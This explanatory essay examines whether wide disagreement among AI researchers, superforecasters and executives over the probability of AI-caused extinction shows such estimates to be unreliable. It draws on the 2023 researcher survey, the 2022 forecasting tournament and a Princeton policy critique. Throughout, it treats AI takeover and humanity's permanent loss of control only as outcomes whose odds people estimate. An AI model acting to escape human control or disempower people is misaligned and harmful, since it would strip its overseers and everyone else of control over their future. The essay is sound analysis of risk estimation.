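# Does wide disagreement among experts show that AI extinction estimates are unreliable?

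## What the estimates are and how far apart they lie

AI researchers, forecasters and executives have put the probability that AI will cause human extinction at anywhere from 0% to more than 99%. People who know the field well disagree about as much as anyone, and months of structured discussion in a 2022 forecasting tournament barely narrowed the gap. Some commentators infer that the estimates carry no information, while others infer only that evidence is scarce, so informed people can interpret it very differently. To choose between these views, it helps to know what the numbers mean, who gave them, and how to measure how far apart they are.

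Estimates of the risk of AI extinction reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and many readers learned from it that AI researchers routinely calculate such odds. Insiders call the number p(doom), but *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) points out that they define doom differently. Some mean the death of every human, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

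### Probabilities for an event that can happen only once

Human extinction has never happened and could happen only once, so nobody can check its probability through repeated trials, as they could by rolling a die many times. An estimate of it is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) for how strongly a person expects the event, given what that person knows and assumes. Someone who gives 5% expects extinction about as strongly as drawing a red ball at random from a bag of 5 red balls and 95 white ones. Two people with different knowledge can give different numbers without either making an arithmetic error. The outcome is unlikely to settle much between them, because a person who said 5% and a person who said 0.01% would both consider humanity's survival more likely than its extinction.

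Suppose five people give the probabilities below. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, here to base 10, so adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by ten.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3.0 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.0 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −1.3 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −0.6 |
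| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 15.2%, and is much higher than the median because of the two high answers. If the most sceptical person switched from 0.1% to one in a million, the median would not change and the mean would fall by 0.02 percentage points, but that person's log-odds would drop from −3 to −6. In larger groups, percentiles are also useful. The 95th percentile is the value that 95% of the answers do not exceed, and the "middle 90%" of answers runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

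Extinction means the death of all humans. Existential catastrophe also includes permanent, severe disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. Its probability is therefore at least as high as that of extinction, and can be much higher. Someone who puts the chance of a permanent AI takeover at 40%, and thinks one takeover in four would kill everyone, could without contradiction give 40% for existential catastrophe and 10% for extinction.

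### What AI researchers answered in 2023

The largest set of answers comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the views of 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and one journal). About 15% of the roughly 20,000 people contacted took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* by Katja Grace, who leads the survey. The respondents know how AI systems work but, as Grace and her co-authors acknowledge, they are not necessarily skilled forecasters or experts on the non-technical forces that will shape the technology.

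The team randomly assigned each researcher one of three wordings of a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is existential catastrophe in the sense above.

- 1,321 people gave the probability of this outcome from future AI advances in general, with no time limit. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.
- 661 people gave the probability that it would come about through human inability to control advanced AI, again with no time limit. The median was 10%.
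- 655 people gave the probability that AI advances would bring it about within the next 100 years. The median was 5%.

The 10% looks odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than AI causing the catastrophe in any way. Different people answered each wording, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a difference of a few points between medians in this survey should not count for much.

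Almost everyone also answered a question that assumed "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% of that group still put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome. Much of the uncertainty in the survey therefore comes from individual respondents who consider both very good and very bad futures possible, and it would remain even if they all agreed with one another.

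*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) is mainly about the estimates that AI systems give, but it also reports the spread of the 1,321 general answers from people for comparison. These answers varied widely, from 0% to 100%, and the middle 90% of them ran from 0% to 70%. Even without the most extreme twentieth at each end, some people answered zero and others thought the catastrophe more than twice as likely to happen as not. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23.0 percentage points.

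That figure is larger than the mean itself, and the answers cannot go below zero, so most are bunched near the bottom, with a long tail upwards, rather than forming a bell curve around the mean. Hardly any respondents held a view close to the mean of 16.2%. The median was 5%, so at least half gave 5% or less, and Grace and colleagues found that 47% gave at least 10%. At most a few per cent gave an answer in between, which suggests that people were picking round numbers rather than computing their estimates.

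It is also unclear how much of the 5% is about extinction. Grace chose the broader wording to include futures that amount to the end of humanity even though some people remain alive. But she notes that some respondents mentioned other disasters in open comments, and that AI researchers seem, anecdotally, to worry more about outcomes short of extinction. A headline reporting "a 5% risk of extinction" goes beyond what the respondents answered.

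The 2022 wave of the survey was smaller, with 738 respondents from two conferences, of whom only 149 answered the general question. Their median was also 5%. On the question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%, as it had been in 2016. Over the fourteen months between the two waves, the same community moved its date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, but its typical estimate of catastrophe hardly changed. Other samples have given lower estimates. In a 2019 survey of 524 researchers, which Grace and colleagues cite, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%.

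### Newer surveys

The 2023 answers are now three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but its results were not yet out in late 2025, and Kauk's comparison of November 2026 uses the 2023 data. More recent surveys used different questions or sampled different groups.

In February 2026, attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, answered a survey, and 59 of them let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The median is five times that for the general question in the 2023 survey, although the outcome is nearly the same and the tighter deadline should lower the estimate. People who come to such a summit have mostly made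 AI risk their career, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought the risk negligible, so the figure reflects this community's beliefs and is no guide to those of AI researchers at large. Audiences at public events can be self-selected in a similar way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people at a Harvard event on the subject, who answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey before the event began.

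A panel with a wider membership gave much lower estimates for a less severe disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, launched a standing panel of experts in June 2025. Its members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026 they estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030.

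| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The estimates are for a catastrophe, which could kill a tenth of humanity and leave billions alive, so they are not extinction estimates. The same people's median estimate rises by a factor of 125 from the top left of the table to the bottom right. Two experts who disagreed about the speed of AI progress, but agreed on what would follow from it, could differ fivefold on the risk up to 2100.

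Other recent surveys are not directly comparable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a three-round study with 272 international experts in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for instance, was enough to count as catastrophic. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation) describes a survey in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" but did not request a probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey of AI researchers that made news in November 2026. More than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the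 most advanced systems, but people with very different estimates of the risk could share that policy preference.

### The personal figures of September 2026

After Coxon's resignation, several well-known researchers gave their own estimates. Klainerman (2026), a mathematician who considers fears of extinction widely exaggerated, lists three of these estimates with their conditions in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* includes a fourth, and Scribner collected others, some older.

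| Person | Outcome | Time horizon or condition | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | extinction | within ten years | over 10% | Klainerman |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | extinction | none reported | at least 10% | The Jerusalem Post |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and DeepMind | extinction | none reported | about 50% | Klainerman |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% | Klainerman |
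| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | "doom", undefined | none reported | 10–20% | Scribner |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | a catastrophic outcome | none reported | 10–25% | Scribner |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "doom", undefined | none reported | 99.99% | Scribner |

Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, gives no number but thinks doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Paul Christiano, a veteran of AI safety research, also used words instead of a number. He sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. One reader may take "meaningful risk" to mean 2% and another 30%.

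These people volunteered their figures during a public alarm, and a list of them doesn't show how common each view is. Hubinger's "over 10%" and Williams's 70% are hard to compare because Williams's number holds only if governments and companies do nothing to restrain AI. If the chance of that were one in ten, the scenario would contribute 7 percentage points to his overall estimate, and the rest would depend on how dangerous he thinks a regulated or slower course would be. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities, presumably including himself, is "just giving you their gut feeling".

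### Why the gap looks different in percentage points and in odds

Which estimates are furthest apart depends on the scale used to compare them. Estimates of 0.01% and 1% differ by less than one percentage point, while estimates of 20% and 50% differ by 30 points. In odds, the first pair differs by a factor of about 100 and the second by a factor of 4. Both scales are valid, but they answer different questions.

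Percentage points suit decisions that weigh harm by its probability. With about eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk corresponds to 80 million expected deaths. Moving from 0.01% to 1% adds about 79 million to the expected toll, and moving from 20% to 50% adds 2.4 billion. Odds suit questions about evidence, because of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information:

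new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Raising someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 50% takes evidence with a ratio of 4. Raising an estimate from 0.01% to 1% takes evidence with a ratio of about 100, even though the final estimate is far lower.

How spread out the answers to the 2023 survey look depends on whether they are measured in percentage points or log odds. In percentage points, the lower half of the respondents look nearly unanimous, since their answers all fall between 0% and 5%, and the disagreement seems to lie with the people who answered 20%, 50% or 90%. The standard deviation was 23 points, which is moderate to large given that the maximum possible with a mean of 16.2% is about 37, reached if everybody answered either 0% or 100%. In log odds,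 the upper half is closer together, with the odds at the 95th percentile (70%) 44 times the odds at the median (5%). The lower half has no lower limit on this scale, because a probability of zero has odds of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Taken literally, an answer of 0% means that the event is impossible and that no evidence could change the estimate, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Few researchers probably meant that. Grace writes that she would not be surprised if many people who answered 0% or 1% meant a tiny fraction of a percent. Nobody knows which fraction they meant, and the measured distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles depends almost entirely on which one we assume.

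| If "0%" stands for | Distance to 70% in percentage points | Distance to 70% as a ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 231 |
| 0.1% | 69.9 | 2,331 |
| 0.01% | 69.99 | 23,331 |
| 0.0001% | 69.9999 | about 2.3 million |

Kauk had the same difficulty when plotting the answers on a logarithmic scale, and drew everything at or below 0.1%, including zeros, along the bottom edge of the chart. The problem barely affects the survey's summary figures. AI Impacts notes that the median is the same whether a sceptic meant 1% or one in a million, and that the mean hardly changes. If a quarter of all respondents had written 1% but meant one in a million, the mean would be too high by a quarter of a percentage point.

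## The 2022 tournament and its lack of convergence

People who answer a survey alone may disagree only because they haven't heard each other's reasons. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, gave people with opposing views months to exchange reasons and offered prizes for explaining them well. Participants included AI experts and superforecasters, who have top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a year or two. When the XPT closed, the typical AI expert still thought human extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the typical superforecaster did.

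### Who took part

The organisers' report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), covers 169 forecasters. It puts the final expert sample at 80, which leaves 89 superforecasters. Some later summaries reverse these figures, but the results fit the report's split, since 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI extinction.

Of the 80 experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate, and 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general. The organisers wrote to university departments, company laboratories and organisations working on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, recalled in a podcast interview, *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that about 500 people applied. Two analysts independently judged the applicants' expertise from their publications and work history,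 and a third settled disagreements.

Many of the experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI risk as a priority. About 42% of them had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts spent more than 200 hours working on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Karger called the expert group a convenience sample and did not claim that it represented experts in general.

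### Four stages of forecasting and argument

Participants faced 59 questions, according to Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Everyone had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe, and each person also received a random subset of the other 45 or so, which covered nearer-term matters such as spending on the largest AI training runs. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. A future in which humanity survives but permanently loses control would not have counted as extinction, although the 2023 survey of AI researchers included it under existential catastrophe.

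The tournament had four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and the members argued and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise a last time.

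At every stage participants explained their numbers in writing, producing more than five million words of explanations and comments. Each team also summarised its main arguments. On AI extinction, the sceptics relied heavily on the argument that killing all but 5,000 people would be logistically difficult, because it would mean hunting down islanders, desert dwellers and isolated tribes who pose no threat to a machine. They also noted that earlier predictions of human-level AI had failed. Those with higher estimates pointed to the speed of recent progress and to weapons such as engineered pathogens.

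Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The organisers also set money aside to reward accuracy on the short-range questions, to be paid in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule, which gives people the best expected score when they state what they really believe. Under one such rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If someone believes an event has a 30% chance and states the probability p, their expected penalty is 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p². This is 0.21 if they state 30% and 0.25 if they state 10%.

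No such rule could work for extinction by 2100, because the payment would come too late to motivate anyone, and if humanity did go extinct, nobody would be left to receive it.

### How reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose judging forecasters on such questions by how well they predict one another's judgments, and focus on a method called reciprocal scoring. In the XPT, participants first gave their own probability of AI extinction by 2100, and no money depended on that number. They then separately predicted the answers of the superforecasters and of the experts in the field, without seeing either. The organisers gave higher scores to predictions that were closer to the groups' actual answers.

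A participant who believed the probability was 20% but expected the superforecasters to answer 0.4% did best by giving 20% as a personal belief and 0.4% as the prediction of their answer. The tournament's headline figures are the personal beliefs, so it is wrong to call them incentivised forecasts.

Such a scheme should lead teams toward the truth. In the simplest case, teams earn money by matching each other's answers but cannot confer, so they need a common target. If everyone expects the others to try for accuracy, the natural target is the answer that the evidence best supports, which gives each team a reason to study the evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls this answer a Schelling point, the game theory term for a choice that people converge on without communicating.

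Much depends on whose answers people have to predict. Karger's example was a random New Yorker. A forecaster paid to guess that person's answer to a hard question might sensibly write 50% and learn nothing about the subject. The method also works only if the truth is a more obvious guess than any alternative, such as a well-known published number. The background documents for the XPT's AI questions listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were 5%.

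Reciprocal scoring also assumes that forecasters expect the reasons that persuade them to persuade the others, and this assumption matters more for AI. Someone who puts the risk at 20% because of an argument that superforecasters usually dismiss will score better by predicting their estimate than by reporting 20%. When people know that they persistently disagree, reciprocal scoring measures how well they know each other's opinions, which may or may not reflect how well they know the subject.

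Reciprocal scoring has done well where researchers could check it. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and others to a proper scoring rule based on real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. Karger described an experiment of this kind to Rodriguez and Harris, with 1,500 members of the public split into three equal groups. One group just stated its views, the second earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The questions resolved soon afterwards, and superforecasters have a proven record on such questions, but nobody has a record on questions about 2100.

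### How likely the participants thought extinction was

The table gives median forecasts for 2100. The expert figures come from specialists in the relevant field, except in the two rows about all causes, which cover all the experts.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
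| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% | about 1 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |

Both groups considered AI the most likely cause of extinction among those they forecast. The superforecasters put extinction from engineered pathogens at only 0.01%, but that figure comes from a single survey after the tournament. The teams never debated the question because the funders worried that doing so might spread dangerous information. For catastrophes that leave most people alive, the superforecasters considered nuclear war (4%) a more likely cause than AI.

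Experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, as the organisers stressed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). As a ratio, the gap on AI extinction was hardly larger than the gap on nuclear extinction, so whatever separated the two groups was not entirely specific to AI. They agreed about asteroids and other natural causes, for which, as Karger pointed out, millions of years of data give a rough frequency. That agreement is evidence against the idea that experts simply inflate every small probability.

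The size of the gap between the two groups also depends on the deadline. For AI extinction by 2030, the AI experts' median was 0.02%, which is 200 times the superforecasters' median of 0.0001%, or one in a million. For extinction by 2050, the medians were 1.1% and 0.03%, a ratio of 37. As the deadline moves later, the ratio shrinks but the difference in percentage points grows.

The medians don't show most of the disagreement within each group. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, so a quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median. The AI experts disagreed with one another far more than the typical expert disagreed with the typical superforecaster. In odds, the top of the experts' middle range is 54 times the bottom, while the two groups' medians differ by a factor of 8. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1%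 or less.

Individual answers ranged much more widely. On AI extinction by 2030, the lowest superforecaster answer was 0 at every stage, and the highest at the first stage was 21.9%. Anyone who gives 21.9% for 2030 must, to be consistent, give at least as much for 2100. The organisers cut off the report's charts a little above the 95th percentile, so readers can easily miss such extremes. The anonymised individual forecasts are public in the institute's data release, *xpt-lib*. The organisers' analysis leaves out a handful of valid forecasts because the platform recorded their submission times wrongly.

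### How far the groups moved

Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris the median estimates of the probability of AI extinction by 2100 from the beginning and end of the tournament. The last two rows below are derived from those medians.

| | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Ratio of odds | 12.7 | 8.1 |

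The gap between the experts and the superforecasters halved in percentage points but shrank by less than a fifth on the log-odds scale. It narrowed only because the experts lowered their estimates. The superforecasters also lowered theirs slightly. If both groups had given weight to the other's opinion, the superforecasters' median should have risen.

The change in the gap is statistically significant by the usual test only if the participants' forecasts are treated as independent, but the participants had spent months talking to one another. Karger added that news during the tournament, rather than argument, might have made the experts less worried. He also saw some convergence on AI extinction by 2050 and on extinction from all causes, but called persuasion overall "largely a wash". In their report, Karger and his co-authors described the overall movement as minimal.

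The gap between two groups' medians can also shrink without individuals' estimates getting closer together. After one stage with fellow experts and two more with access to superforecasters' views, the AI experts still had not reached a consensus, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

Dropout makes the changes in forecasts harder to interpret. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who left early could not respond to later arguments, so the tournament may understate how far a full group would have moved. Karger thought this was a serious problem for measuring changes of mind. He worried less about the level of the final forecasts, because those who stayed had changed little. He thought those who left would not have changed much either, but this is a guess, since they had stopped answering.

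### Why better predictors of others gave lower risks

Superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring, and within both groups the people with higher scores gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts gave 0.08% for AI extinction by 2050 and 3% for AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 1.1% and 12% for AI experts overall.

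The superforecasters' lead in predicting other people's answers came from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equal at predicting experts. Superforecasters form a small circle and have often discussed forecasts with one another, which gave them an advantage in guessing their colleagues' answers that had nothing to do with AI. This weakens the case for favouring the lower estimates on the grounds that skill at predicting people goes with skill at predicting the world.

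Projection could also produce the pattern. If people assume that others think as they do, a person who puts the risk at 0.4% will predict the superforecasters' final median almost perfectly and miss the AI experts' median of 3% by 2.6 percentage points. A person who puts it at 12% will miss the two medians by 11.6 and 9 points. The first person scores better on both without knowing any more about AI or about other people. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. This is consistent with projection, but it does not rule out that these people also had poorer judgment.

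A more direct check would compare forecasters' accuracy on questions that have since resolved, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

### The organisers' explanations

Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants had always followed Bayes' rule. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome will embarrass them. As support, they note that the strong proponents of AI risk were particularly extreme in their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones, where errors would soon have been exposed. However, the same pattern would appear if those people sincerely expected the danger to arrive late and suddenly.

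In the interview, Karger said that people with strongly held beliefs rarely change them. He had followed the discussions as they happened, and said they ranged from excellent to something like two ten-year-olds arguing about a subject they did not understand. In one exchange, he recalled, an expert based a forecast on the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and no evidence at all, and the exchange made no progress. In other discussions, participants revised their forecasts when someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked.

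People who gave high probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give high ones for disasters involving pathogens and nuclear weapons. Karger suggested that participants might differ in how fragile they think the world is, which a debate about AI alone would do little to change. He also suggested that some might expect AI to make biological and nuclear disasters more likely, so that one belief affects several forecasts.

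### Limits of the design

Participants who commented on the institute's announcement described limited engagement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and usually waited more than a week for feedback, by which time the details were no longer fresh. Their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another wanted calls to examine assumptions in depth, and doubted that comment threads could do justice to such complex subjects. The organisers didn't require any set hours of conversation or provide a mediator to find out why two people disagreed. Karger said afterwards that he would ask fewer questions and structure the debates more. But even among the most active participants, few changed their minds, so more effort of the same kind might not have helped. A 2023 follow-up that devoted far more time to AI alone also produced little convergence.

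Participants disagreed most on the long-run questions, where the incentives were weakest. They could win money for explaining their views well and for predicting other people's views, but not for correcting their own probabilities.

Recruitment may have biased the figures in either direction. The most worried specialists may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend about 50 hours forecasting them, which would make the expert median too low. Some have argued that experts willing to join such an unusual project are more open than most to unorthodox ideas, which would make the expert median too high. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Their absence could have raised the superforecasters' figure.

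The estimates may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. In a parallel survey, several hundred members of the public gave a median of 2% for AI extinction by 2100, between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. The organisers then showed the same people the probabilities of eight or ten rare events and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Part of this drop was probably anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. When the organisers removed the lowest examples in a later test, several people picked the lowest number still on the list. They may have wanted to express "extremely unlikely" without having a particular figure in mind. Superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, and many experts had formed their views beforehand, so both groups' answers should change less than the public's. As of the interview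 in September 2024, nobody had run the experiment on either group.

The forecasts are also old. The XPT closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of artificial general intelligence by 2070 was only 13%. The survey defined the term as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that transforms the economy as profoundly. It also asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if such AI arrived by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who replied gave 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction without that assumption. The AI experts who replied, fewer than 25 of them, gave 6%, compared with 2% without it. With the assumption, the ratio between the two groups' estimates fell from about 9 to 6, but the difference grew from 1.8 to 5 percentage points.

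## The argument from disagreement to unreliability

Some critics conclude from results like these that governments should leave the estimates out of policy. The best-known statement of this view is AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote for their newsletter in July 2024. They use "unreliable" in the everyday sense of untrustworthy. At its strongest, the argument from disagreement has four premises:

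1. Estimates of the probability of AI extinction differ by orders of magnitude, that is, by factors of ten, a hundred or more.
2. The people who gave them are comparably well informed and have heard each other's reasons.
3. If the numbers tracked evidence, they would lie much closer together after such an exchange.
4. Nothing independent of the forecasters' own judgment shows whose number is right.

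If all four hold, the argument goes, the numbers should not guide policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor take their evidence of disagreement from the XPT, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. In it, a fairly high expert estimate was at least 100 times a fairly low superforecaster estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the participants had deep expertise and spent months trying to persuade each other. That description is somewhat generous, since most of the superforecasters were not AI specialists and some participants reported very little real exchange.

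They come close to claiming that evidence-based estimates would converge, though they do not spell it out. In their view, almost no available evidence could move anyone's estimate of AI extinction far, so they suspect that the forecasts mostly reflect people's priors. Agreement would not reassure them either. Now that the XPT's medians are public, they expect future forecasters to start from those figures and adjust them slightly, which would narrow the range without anyone knowing more. This position is not entirely consistent, because if a failure to converge counts against the estimates, convergence must count at least a little in their favour. But their case doesn't depend much on this point, because they object mainly to the lack of grounds for the estimates and treat the disagreement as a result of it. By their standard, a unanimous estimate of 5% with no grounds behind it would be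 as useless as the present spread.

### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking for trust in their personal judgment.

Insurers use induction to estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on the choice, but insurers can tolerate that. The choice is harder in geopolitics. Philip Tetlock, one of the XPT's organisers, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI extinction, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths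 as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A reader suggested encounters between unequal societies, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, but that comparison applies only once AI is both more intelligent than people and separate from them, and much of the dispute is about whether that will happen.

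Even plentiful data on smaller disasters may not yield a reliable estimate of extinction risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular curve. Extending that curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously. The pattern holds over three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers another seven, so a slight downward bend in the curve could make the chance at least a thousand times smaller.

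Researchers can deduce the risk from asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear weapons tests help physicists work out how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The closest equivalent for AI is a set of attempts to work out how much computation human-level AI would need. These rest on the assumption that a machine needs roughly as much as a human brain, which is far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and they don't cover loss of control.

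That leaves personal judgment, which a forecaster can support with a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who has predicted many elections correctly and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe it, because skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. They also calculate that no realistic number of past forecasts could show that a forecaster habitually exaggerates tiny risks.

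Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to giving probabilities for one-off events. They call their argument empirical, meaning that better evidence could in theory overcome it, and they treat the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree. They welcome forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results or economic effects, on which forecasters can build a track record. But better evidence could not overcome some of their reasons, such as their argument that no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong. That limit applies to every model, so if it ruled out estimates of AI extinction, it would also rule out much ordinary risk assessment.

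### From doubtful numbers to policy

The argument moves from four premises about what people know to a conclusion about what governments should do. To connect them, Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One of their examples is a ban on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The ban would harm companies and users who benefit from these models, so the government would owe them a reason they could accept.

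On this principle, wide disagreement would also be an obstacle to policy, even if it were no evidence of who was mistaken. Suppose that 12% is the best estimate, but many reasonable people believe 0.1%. The government still could not impose heavy restrictions that only the 12% would justify. The principle applies only to the state, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find the forecasts helpful.

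Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about officials using AI extinction estimates in cost-benefit calculations. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development, so raising an estimate from 0.01% to 1% without any basis could transform policy. People also interpret the same number differently. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

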